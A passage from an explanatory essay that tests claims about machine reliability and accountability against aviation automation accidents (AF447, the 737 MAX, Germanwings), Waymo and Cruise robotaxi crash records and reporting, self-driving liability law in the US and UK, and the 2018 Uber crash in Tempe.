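|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
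| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with flight-envelope protection | 0.04 |

The rates are ten-year averages, which run to 2025 for generations 3 and 4. For the other two generations, they are the last that Airbus gives from before their traffic dwindled, so they describe flying in an earlier era. Air traffic control, airports, weather forecasting and engines have all improved since. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture, as well as technology, for safer flying. From the 1980s, for example, airlines taught crew resource management, which trained crews to share work and to challenge a captain who was making a mistake.

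Generations 3 and 4 are easier to compare, because both rates cover the same ten years and both kinds of aircraft have two pilots. Generation 4's fatal accident rate is less than a third of generation 3's. Some of this difference may come from the airlines, their routes or the age of the aircraft. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025.

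The kinds of accident that declined are stronger evidence for the technology than the totals. Crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground fell by 87% between generations 2 and 3, after manufacturers added map displays and terrain warnings. Fatal losses of control in flight fell by 91% between generations 3 and 4, according to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, and generation 4 had none in the last decade. The new equipment should prevent these kinds of accident, so technology probably deserves much of the credit. But terrain warnings help a pilot to fly, and envelope protection catches only certain errors, so the declines don't show what would happen with no pilot on board.

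Accident counts also depend on what is included. Airbus counts three fatal accidents in 2025, while the airline association IATA counts eight, with 394 deaths, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026). IATA includes the Boeing 787 crash at Ahmedabad in June, which killed 241 people on board, but Airbus leaves it out until investigators have classified it. Airbus's generation 4 rate also excludes all the accidents described below. Air France 447 and Germanwings 9525 crashed more than ten years ago, and Airbus would leave out Germanwings anyway because it excludes suicides. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are recent enough, but Airbus puts the MAX in generation 3 with the older 737s, although new software played a central part in both crashes.

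### Air France 447 and the ironies of automation

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigator, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without consistent airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers reverted to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft from stalling. The captain was on his rest break, so two co-pilots were at the controls.

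The co-pilot who took over pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled. He needed only to hold a normal pitch and engine setting. The speed readings recovered within about a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. Then the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data used for the warning, and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

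Either co-pilot could have intervened, and so could the captain for a short while after he came back. But investigators found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The two sidesticks on this Airbus do not move together, so it was hard for one pilot to see that the other was pulling back.

The pilots died in the crash, so the courts tried the companies. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. The judges found that both had been negligent, but that it was not certain their negligence had caused the crash. They still held the companies liable in civil law. Prosecutors appealed, and the appeal court tried both companies again in the autumn of 2025. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the crash to illustrate her idea of a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a wider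 failure.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the co-pilots' predicament 26 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants. She wrote that designers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, but leave the operators with the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

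People are badly placed to monitor an automatic system or to take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Skills also fade without use, so an operator who normally only watches will be out of practice when he has to take over. By then something has already gone wrong, and the task needs more skill than usual. An automatic system can make things worse by compensating for a growing fault, hiding the fault until it can no longer do so.

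Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise automatic plants had learned their skills by running them manually, and that their successors would lack this experience. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on training. She proposed short periods of manual control in each shift and practice on simulators, although simulators can't prepare operators for specific failures that nobody has foreseen.

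In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly adequate. They had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of where they were without a map display. This suggests that pilots lose the habit of thinking ahead of the aircraft before they lose the ability to steer it.

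Watson might reply that airliners should then have no pilots, just as lifts no longer have operators. That would solve the problem of rusty skills, but the machine would have to handle every failure that pilots now handle, and its designers would have to anticipate those failures.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's designers did not adequately anticipate what would happen if a sensor failed on the 737 MAX. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically adjusted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down, and do so again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it.

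This happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and killed 189 people. Indonesian investigators reported in 2019 that a repaired sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. The captain corrected the nose-down movements more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who did not correct them enough. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so neither man knew it existed.

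The day before, other pilots had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped them diagnose a runaway tail adjustment, and they switched off the electric motor driving it and landed safely. Pilots could therefore intervene, but Boeing had assumed that an ordinary crew would recognise the problem within seconds, amid several other warnings.

The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did know about MCAS when the same thing happened to them on 10 March 2019. They switched off the electric motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail with the manual wheel. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died. The Ethiopian investigators' final report in 2022 blamed MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed about the software, but objected that the investigators had paid too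 little attention to the crew, who had left the engines near take-off power.

*Machines Make Mistakes* (Dhar, 2019), published seventeen days after the second crash, called for designs that give operators enough notice to take over. MAX pilots would also have needed to know which system they were taking over from. Boeing's revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors, activates only once per event and never pushes the nose down so hard that a pilot can't counteract it by pulling back.

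The crashes bear directly on Watson's claim that machines are more accountable. Flight recorders showed each movement that MCAS had ordered, but deciding who should answer for it took years:

- In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge that its employees had deceived regulators about MCAS. Most of the money went to airlines.
- In 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot and the only individual whom prosecutors had charged.
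- Prosecutors later decided that Boeing had broken the settlement, but then agreed to drop the case, and a judge dismissed it in November 2025.

Boeing also accepted civil liability to the families of those killed in Ethiopia. The company paid, but no individual went to prison, even though the technical causes were unusually clear.

### Germanwings 9525

The strongest support for Watson's argument is a crash in which the automation worked as designed. On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. His co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and set the autopilot to descend. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA concluded in 2016 that Lubitz had acted deliberately.

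The essay on The Conversation doubts that a computer in charge of a vehicle will ever become suicidal or act malevolently, and the Lubitz case gives this point real force. His passengers had no reason to suspect him. He seemed to meet all the usual conditions for trusting a pilot, since he had passed his tests, held a licence and shared every danger with them. His was not the first such case, as investigators had reached a similar conclusion about the captain of a Mozambican airliner that crashed in 2013.

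The autopilot worked as designed and flew to the height that a pilot had selected. Nothing in the system blocked a height below the mountains, so, as with any machine that reliably carries out instructions, its safety depended on the person giving them.

During the descent, only Lubitz could have changed the outcome. The captain tried to break down the door, but airlines had fitted reinforced doors after the hijackings of September 2001 to keep people out. Controllers called repeatedly and got no answer, and they could not fly the aircraft from the ground. A remote override might have saved the aircraft, but it would also have given hijackers or hackers something new to attack.

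Other people might have intervened earlier. Lubitz had suffered from severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate would lapse if the depression returned. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Neither Lubitz nor any of his doctors told the airline or the aviation authority about his illness. The BEA asked for clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality to protect the public.

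German prosecutors closed their investigation in 2017 without charging anyone, because they found no living person to blame. In 2021 an appeal court in Hamm rejected claims for further damages from Germanwings' parent company, Lufthansa, ruling that checking pilots' medical fitness was the state's responsibility. Lubitz was clearly responsible for the deaths, since he planned the descent and carried it out. But this was of little use to the families, who could no longer demand an explanation from him. A pilot who crashes an airliner usually dies in it, which weakens the case for preferring a human operator because there is someone to blame.

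After the crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, with the second person as the safeguard against the first. In 2016 it relaxed this advice and let airlines assess the risk themselves.

### Flying with fewer pilots

Automation has already removed people from the cockpit. In the 1940s, a long-distance airliner might carry a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded, despite objections from pilots' unions, that two pilots could safely fly the new jets without an engineer. Accident rates continued to fall, which is better evidence for Watson's view than the general trend, because here machines did replace people. But removing the engineer still left two pilots, who could check each other's work.

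Manufacturers have since proposed "extended minimum crew operations", in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. Airlines already let pilots sleep on long flights, but they carry a third or fourth pilot so that two remain at the controls. The savings could be considerable, since Airbus expects the industry to need 633,000 new pilots between 2025 and 2044.

EASA published a study of the idea in 2025. The researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two. A lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep without anyone noticing, has nobody to catch his mistakes, and has to leave the controls to use the toilet. If something goes wrong, the colleague he wakes may need several minutes before he can think clearly. The researchers had even greater doubts about flying a whole journey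 with a single pilot. EASA's next step is to examine "smart cockpit" technology that might help existing two-pilot crews and perhaps, much later, support smaller ones.

Technology from small aircraft may partly solve the problem of a pilot collapsing in flight. Garmin's Autoland system, which US regulators first approved in 2020, can choose an airport, broadcast its planned actions by radio, fly the approach, land and stop the engines. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. On 20 December 2025 it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver, in what Garmin described as the system's first start-to-finish use in a real emergency.

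The automated radio message reported that the pilot was incapacitated, but the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said this was wrong. The two pilots, the only people on board, had put on oxygen masks when the cabin lost pressure. The system switched itself on because of the thin air. There were mountains below and ice in the clouds, and the pilots did not know why the pressure had failed, so they decided to leave the system on and watch what it did.

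The landing suggests a use for automation that avoids some of Bainbridge's ironies, because the machine was the backup for the humans and does not lose skill between emergencies. But the pilots could have disconnected the system at any time, so the landing does not show that an aircraft is safe with nobody on board who can fly it. One success is also very little evidence of how often the system would fail.

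## Taxis without a driver

Airliners still carry pilots, but members of the public have been riding in cars with no driver since 2020, when Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a robotaxi service in Phoenix. It added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and has since spread to other cities. These cars are the closest equivalent on the road to the automatic lift, because a machine has completely replaced the human. Their crash record tests Watson's claim that machines are more reliable than people, and the investigations after their crashes test his claim that they are more accountable.

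### Who decides what in a robotaxi

| Decision | Ordinary taxi | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Where to go | The passenger | The passenger |
| Which route to take | The driver, sometimes the passenger | The software |
| Speed, lane and braking | The driver | The software |
| What to make of a confusing scene | The driver | The software, which can ask a remote worker |
| Where to stop early | The driver, after the passenger asks | The software, after the passenger presses a button |
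| What to do after a crash | The driver and the passenger | A remote worker and the passenger, if there is one |

A rider orders the car through an app, gets in and presses a button to start. During the ride she can change the destination, tell the car to pull over or call the company's support staff, but she cannot steer or brake. She therefore has about as much control as a passenger in an ordinary taxi. Nearly all of the driver's operational control has passed to software.

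Remote workers have a smaller role. When the software cannot interpret a scene, it can send a question to a person in an office. The software uses the answer as information, but the person does not steer the car. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin sent a question about whether a stopped school bus had its signals on. The remote worker wrongly answered no and the car drove past the bus, according to preliminary findings reported by Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and no crash occurred. Remote workers can therefore still contribute to a car's mistakes, though they are too far away to prevent a collision that develops within a second.

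A rider may feel the driver's absence most when something goes wrong. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* quotes a passenger whose car had just hit a dog. The passenger was trying to reach customer support while a crowd gathered, and was "not sure what to do". In March 2026 a rider in Miami reported that a Waymo had reached the edge of its operating area, braked sharply and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes until a tow truck came. A taxi driver would probably have driven on to the next exit.

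People outside the car also have nobody to talk to. In late 2025 in San Francisco, a cat called KitKat lingered under a stopped Waymo while a woman crouched beside the car and tried to lure him out. The car pulled away and killed him. Critics said a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

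### Crash rates and how Waymo compares them with human driving

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo publishes their crash rates beside an estimate of how often human-driven vehicles would crash over the same distance in the same places. The figures below are vehicles in crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
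|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, 271.3 million miles would produce about 1,023 injury crashes. Waymo's cars had about 182 over that distance, a rate of 0.67 per million miles. That is 841 fewer crashes than expected, a reduction of 82%.

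Some of these percentages are more certain than others. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for its crash rates with the exact Poisson method, which treats crashes as rare, independent events. For 182 crashes, the method gives a range of about 157 to 210, so the reduction in injury crashes is between 79% and 85%. The serious-injury figure implies only three crashes, against about 58 expected. Three crashes are compatible with an underlying average of 0.6 to 8.8, or a reduction of 85% to 99%.

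These ranges allow only for chance in Waymo's own crashes. They do not allow for errors in the human benchmark, which Waymo's researchers build in three steps:

1. They take police-reported crashes and miles travelled from state records for the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles, and leave out freeways.
2. They raise the human rate for injury crashes, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 32% of these crashes never reach the police. Dividing by 0.68 raises the rate by 47%. They make no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.
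3. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

Each step is reasonable, but step 2 makes human drivers look worse, and step 3 probably does too. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers, most recently Kusano and colleagues (2025) in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, but Waymo staff led that research.

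Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) avoided both adjustments in *Rise of the machines*. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They read the descriptions of crashes that robotaxi companies had reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company branding. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of the 736 crashes.

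On this count, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, and human drivers had 4.06. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For injury crashes the ratio is 0.19, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.32. The study is a preprint, and its central judgement is subjective. Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often per mile than human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% less often in San Francisco. In Austin their crash rate was 3% higher, although that figure is based on two Waymo crashes.

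The IIHS estimates that human drivers have 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 3.77. Correcting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes would raise it to about 2.2. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because the IIHS used whole urban areas and Waymo weighted its figure towards the streets its cars use. But Waymo also counts more injury crashes for its own cars than the IIHS does, partly because the IIHS researchers discarded the most minor ones. The ratio of Waymo's crash rate to the human rate is therefore almost the same in both sources, at 0.18 for Waymo and 0.19 for the IIHS. Even if Waymo's higher count for its own cars, 0.67 per million miles, is compared with the IIHS's lower human rate, its cars have 55% fewer injury crashes.

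Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. Nearly half the driverless Waymos in the IIHS's sample of crashes had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint that used a language model to sort crash reports by type, found that 28% of fairly serious crashes injured someone when the car was driverless, compared with 66% when a human was driving. For driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. This finding concerns how often a crash injures someone, and does not show that driverless cars crash more often than Waymo claims. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

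### Whose mistakes caused the crashes

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed the 78 driverless Waymo crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a traffic light. In another 12, someone hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in 12 more, someone hit a moving one. In two crashes nothing touched the Waymo, and in the last four the fault was mixed or unclear.

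The reviewers relied on Waymo's own descriptions, but other figures support their conclusion. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes. A careful driver can avoid hitting the car in front but can do much less to avoid being hit from behind. In the IIHS sample, Waymo's driverless cars were the rear vehicle in two of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes.

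According to Understanding AI, Waymo's worst mistakes came from stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025 a routing error sent a car onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV tried to get round it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's safety statistics exclude such crashes because they count only crashes in which something touches a Waymo. Police data for human drivers have the same limit, so the comparison is fair, but it misses some of the harm a badly stopped car can do to others.

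In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager opened the door of a Waymo travelling at 35 mph and got out. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency services lifted the car off. A human driver would presumably have moved sooner. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Understanding AI that a stop can be judged by whether it was lawful or by whether a taxi would have stopped there. A robotaxi can do well on one test and badly on the other.

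Raw crash counts can mislead because mileage and reporting rules change. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October. The cars were also driving much further, and more than 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury. According to the newspaper, Waymo's reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall is probably due to NHTSA's decision to stop requiring reports of the most trivial damage in June 2025.

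### What the safety record cannot show

Deaths are still too rare for a reliable comparison with human drivers. The Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes involving Waymos, in San Francisco, Dallas and Arizona, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Waymo publishes no separate rate for fatal crashes because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the American average of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in crashes killing three or four people over the distance Waymo's cars have driven, but that average includes rural roads and freeways.

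The published crash rates also cover only surface streets, in cities with little snow. They don't show that a Waymo is safer than a taxi with a human driver, because no public data give comparable crash rates for taxi drivers. The comparison is with all human drivers, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues say this is a legitimate comparison with how people actually drive, but not with how well a person could drive. Crash rates can't show how much safer than a human driver people want a machine to be.

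Most of this evidence is about one company, Waymo, while Watson's claim was about machines in general. Unlike Waymo, other operators publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the best systems have fewer collisions than human drivers, but that nobody can yet say this of the industry as a whole.

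### The child in Santa Monica

In the essay on the University of Manchester's website, Watson's example of a traceable decision was a child running out in front of an autonomous car. A child ran out in front of a Waymo on 23 January 2026.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings. At about 8.30 am, a Waymo had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica and was driving away empty. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in a queue of five and crossed the road quickly, passing between that car and the SUV in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the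 car to the side of the road.

Investigators had the kind of record that Watson promised. Video from the car and from a school camera showed where the girl came from and what the car did, whereas after an ordinary collision they might have had only a shaken driver's memory. In NHTSA's first account, she ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's account, which draws on the video, instead describes a line of vehicles waiting at a stop sign.

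Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 mph before the impact, and that a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model. Waymo may well be right about the braking, but the comparison puts the human in the same situation, so it does little to show whether the car should have been going more slowly beforehand. The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. At 17 mph a car covers 40 feet in less than two seconds. A cautious driver who saw a queue of cars beside a school might have slowed down before any child appeared.

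NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a federal investigation into whether the car drove with appropriate caution, given the time of day and the children nearby, and into how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause of the collision by September 2026.

The Santa Monica case differs from Watson's story because nothing in the published findings suggests that the car had to choose whom to hit. The difficult moral decision was how fast to drive past a school in the morning, and someone at Waymo had made it long before the collision, when setting how the software behaves. That decision did not rest on the kind of broad consensus Watson expected. Regulators began asking about it five days after the car hit a child.

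Traceable mistakes should at least be easier to correct, since one software update can change a whole fleet. School buses have been a difficult test of this. In November 2025 Waymo updated its cars after several had passed buses that were letting children on or off, and in December it filed a recall. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA's filing states that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query will examine whether the fix was adequate, and is not a finding that it failed. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

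### What Cruise left out

Waymo's main rival in 2023 was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and drove off. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. An engineering review later found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to move out of traffic.

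Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning, when it began briefing officials. Its staff tried to play them the full video, but poor internet connections interrupted it, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to show the dragging through the video rather than describe it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash report to NHTSA, and told journalists about the other driver's part but not about the dragging.

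California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The company's chief executive resigned the following month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a further $500,000 to defer prosecution. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

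The robotaxi's cameras had recorded the whole crash. Watson was right that a machine can leave a better record than a person, but this record belonged to a company with a good deal to lose from it, and regulators at first heard only part of the story. A record establishes what happened, but only people and organisations can explain why the company chose that behaviour, apologise to the woman or pay for her treatment. Humans do not always answer for what they do either, as the driver who hit her first shows.

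Cruise's conduct was extreme, but all robotaxi companies write the first account of their own crashes. Jang found that these accounts can affect how outsiders interpret the crashes. Federal crash data include a written description and coded fields for where the vehicles touched. In 26 cases, the coded fields showed that the driverless car had struck the other party. A language model given only the companies' descriptions, with instructions to go by the points of contact alone, produced the same result in only seven of these cases. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had redacted part of nearly every description and all of some. They recommend that NHTSA prohibit complete redaction and require every company to report its mileage.

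### Who answers in law

Driverless taxis have made traffic tickets hard to issue. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo after seeing it make an illegal U-turn. They could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to, so they contacted the company. Texas had already addressed this problem by treating the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law.

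California legislators passed their own remedy, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the manufacturer must report to the Department of Motor Vehicles. Unlike a ticket, the notice carries no fine. But the department can restrict or suspend a company's permit to operate, as it did with Cruise, so a pattern of notices could take a whole fleet off the road, which is a more serious threat to a company than fines.

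An injured person in the United States can usually sue the company for negligence or for a defective product. That may be easier to win than a claim against a private motorist with little insurance, but it can require expert evidence about software that the company controls. Juries can divide the blame between a company and a human who was supposed to be watching the road, as a Florida jury did in 2025 after a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, but a robotaxi has no such person.

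The United Kingdom has a more systematic answer in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which assigns responsibility before any crash happens:

- Every self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer. This company answers for how the vehicle drives. Regulators can fine it, order it to make changes or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation.
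- If the vehicle can travel with nobody in charge, as a robotaxi does, a licensed operator must oversee its journeys and deal with problems such as breakdowns.
- If the vehicle needs someone on board who can take over, the Act calls that person the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, he or she cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from the way it drives.

The immunity has limits. If the car signals the user-in-charge to take over and gives enough warning, they must do so, and they become responsible for the driving once the warning period ends. The user-in-charge also remains responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance. Robotaxi passengers do not need the immunity, because the Act gives them no driving duties. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate victims when an insured vehicle causes an accident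 while driving itself. Victims therefore do not have to identify the software fault themselves, and the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The Act also comes closer than anything in the United States to the consensus that Watson imagined. Ministers must consult on a statement of safety principles and lay it before Parliament. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark. But they will be general, and engineers will still have to decide how to apply them in specific situations, such as outside a school at 8.30 in the morning.

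Most of this is not yet in operation. The Act became law on 20 May 2024, and in June 2025 the government announced plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. The government also brought forward a permit scheme so that companies could run pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

Once the Act's main provisions are in force, a company that does what Cruise did could face criminal prosecution, not just a fine for incomplete paperwork. Withholding safety information from regulators, or giving them false information, will be a specific offence, with a heavier penalty if the vehicle goes on to kill or seriously injure someone. Prosecutors will also be able to charge individuals within the company, who, unlike the company itself, can go to prison.

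## Cars that drive under human supervision

In most cars that can steer themselves today, software does much of the driving, but the person in the driver's seat must watch the road the whole time and take over when something goes wrong. Britain's user-in-charge, by contrast, will be free to look away until the car alerts them to take over. Companies test unfinished systems on public roads with a paid operator supervising from the driver's seat. Tesla and other carmakers sell a version to the public that the owner must supervise.

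Human supervision should satisfy Watson's passengers, who are content as long as a human appears to be in charge. But in the two fatal American crashes described below, the person in the driver's seat could steer and brake but was paying attention to a phone.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was alone in the car. The road was dry and had street lighting, but no crosswalk where Herzberg crossed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the crash from the car's records.

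| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
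| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber had its operators practise for this on a closed course, with motorised dummies as jaywalkers.

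When the software finally registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it held off hard braking for one second. Uber's engineers had programmed this delay because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or look for another path, and the operator could take over, but the car did not warn her that the delay had begun. If hard braking could still prevent a collision after the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise, it would only sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

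The design therefore depended on Vasquez. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. A television show was streaming to her account throughout the trip. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She started to turn the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked only after the impact.

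Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet computer, but its log showed no activity at the time. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading work messages on her company phone and only listening to the show.

The operator probably had time to prevent the crash. Based on the police estimate of the car's braking on that road, it needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph, or just under 170 feet if the driver took 1.5 seconds to react. The car was about 350 feet from Herzberg when the radar first detected her. In a test four nights later, an officer driving the same car saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. He was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test overstates how far away an ordinary driver would have seen her, but the car needed much less distance than that to stop. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have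 avoided the collision or made it less severe.

Several of Uber's decisions had left the car with so little protection against an inattentive operator:

- Uber switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its system on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran this test of its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the result is probably somewhat generous.
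- In the autumn of 2017 Uber stopped putting two people in each car. The second had sat beside the driver and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber moved this task to a tablet for the driver, which let it run more cars.
- Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash.
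- Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

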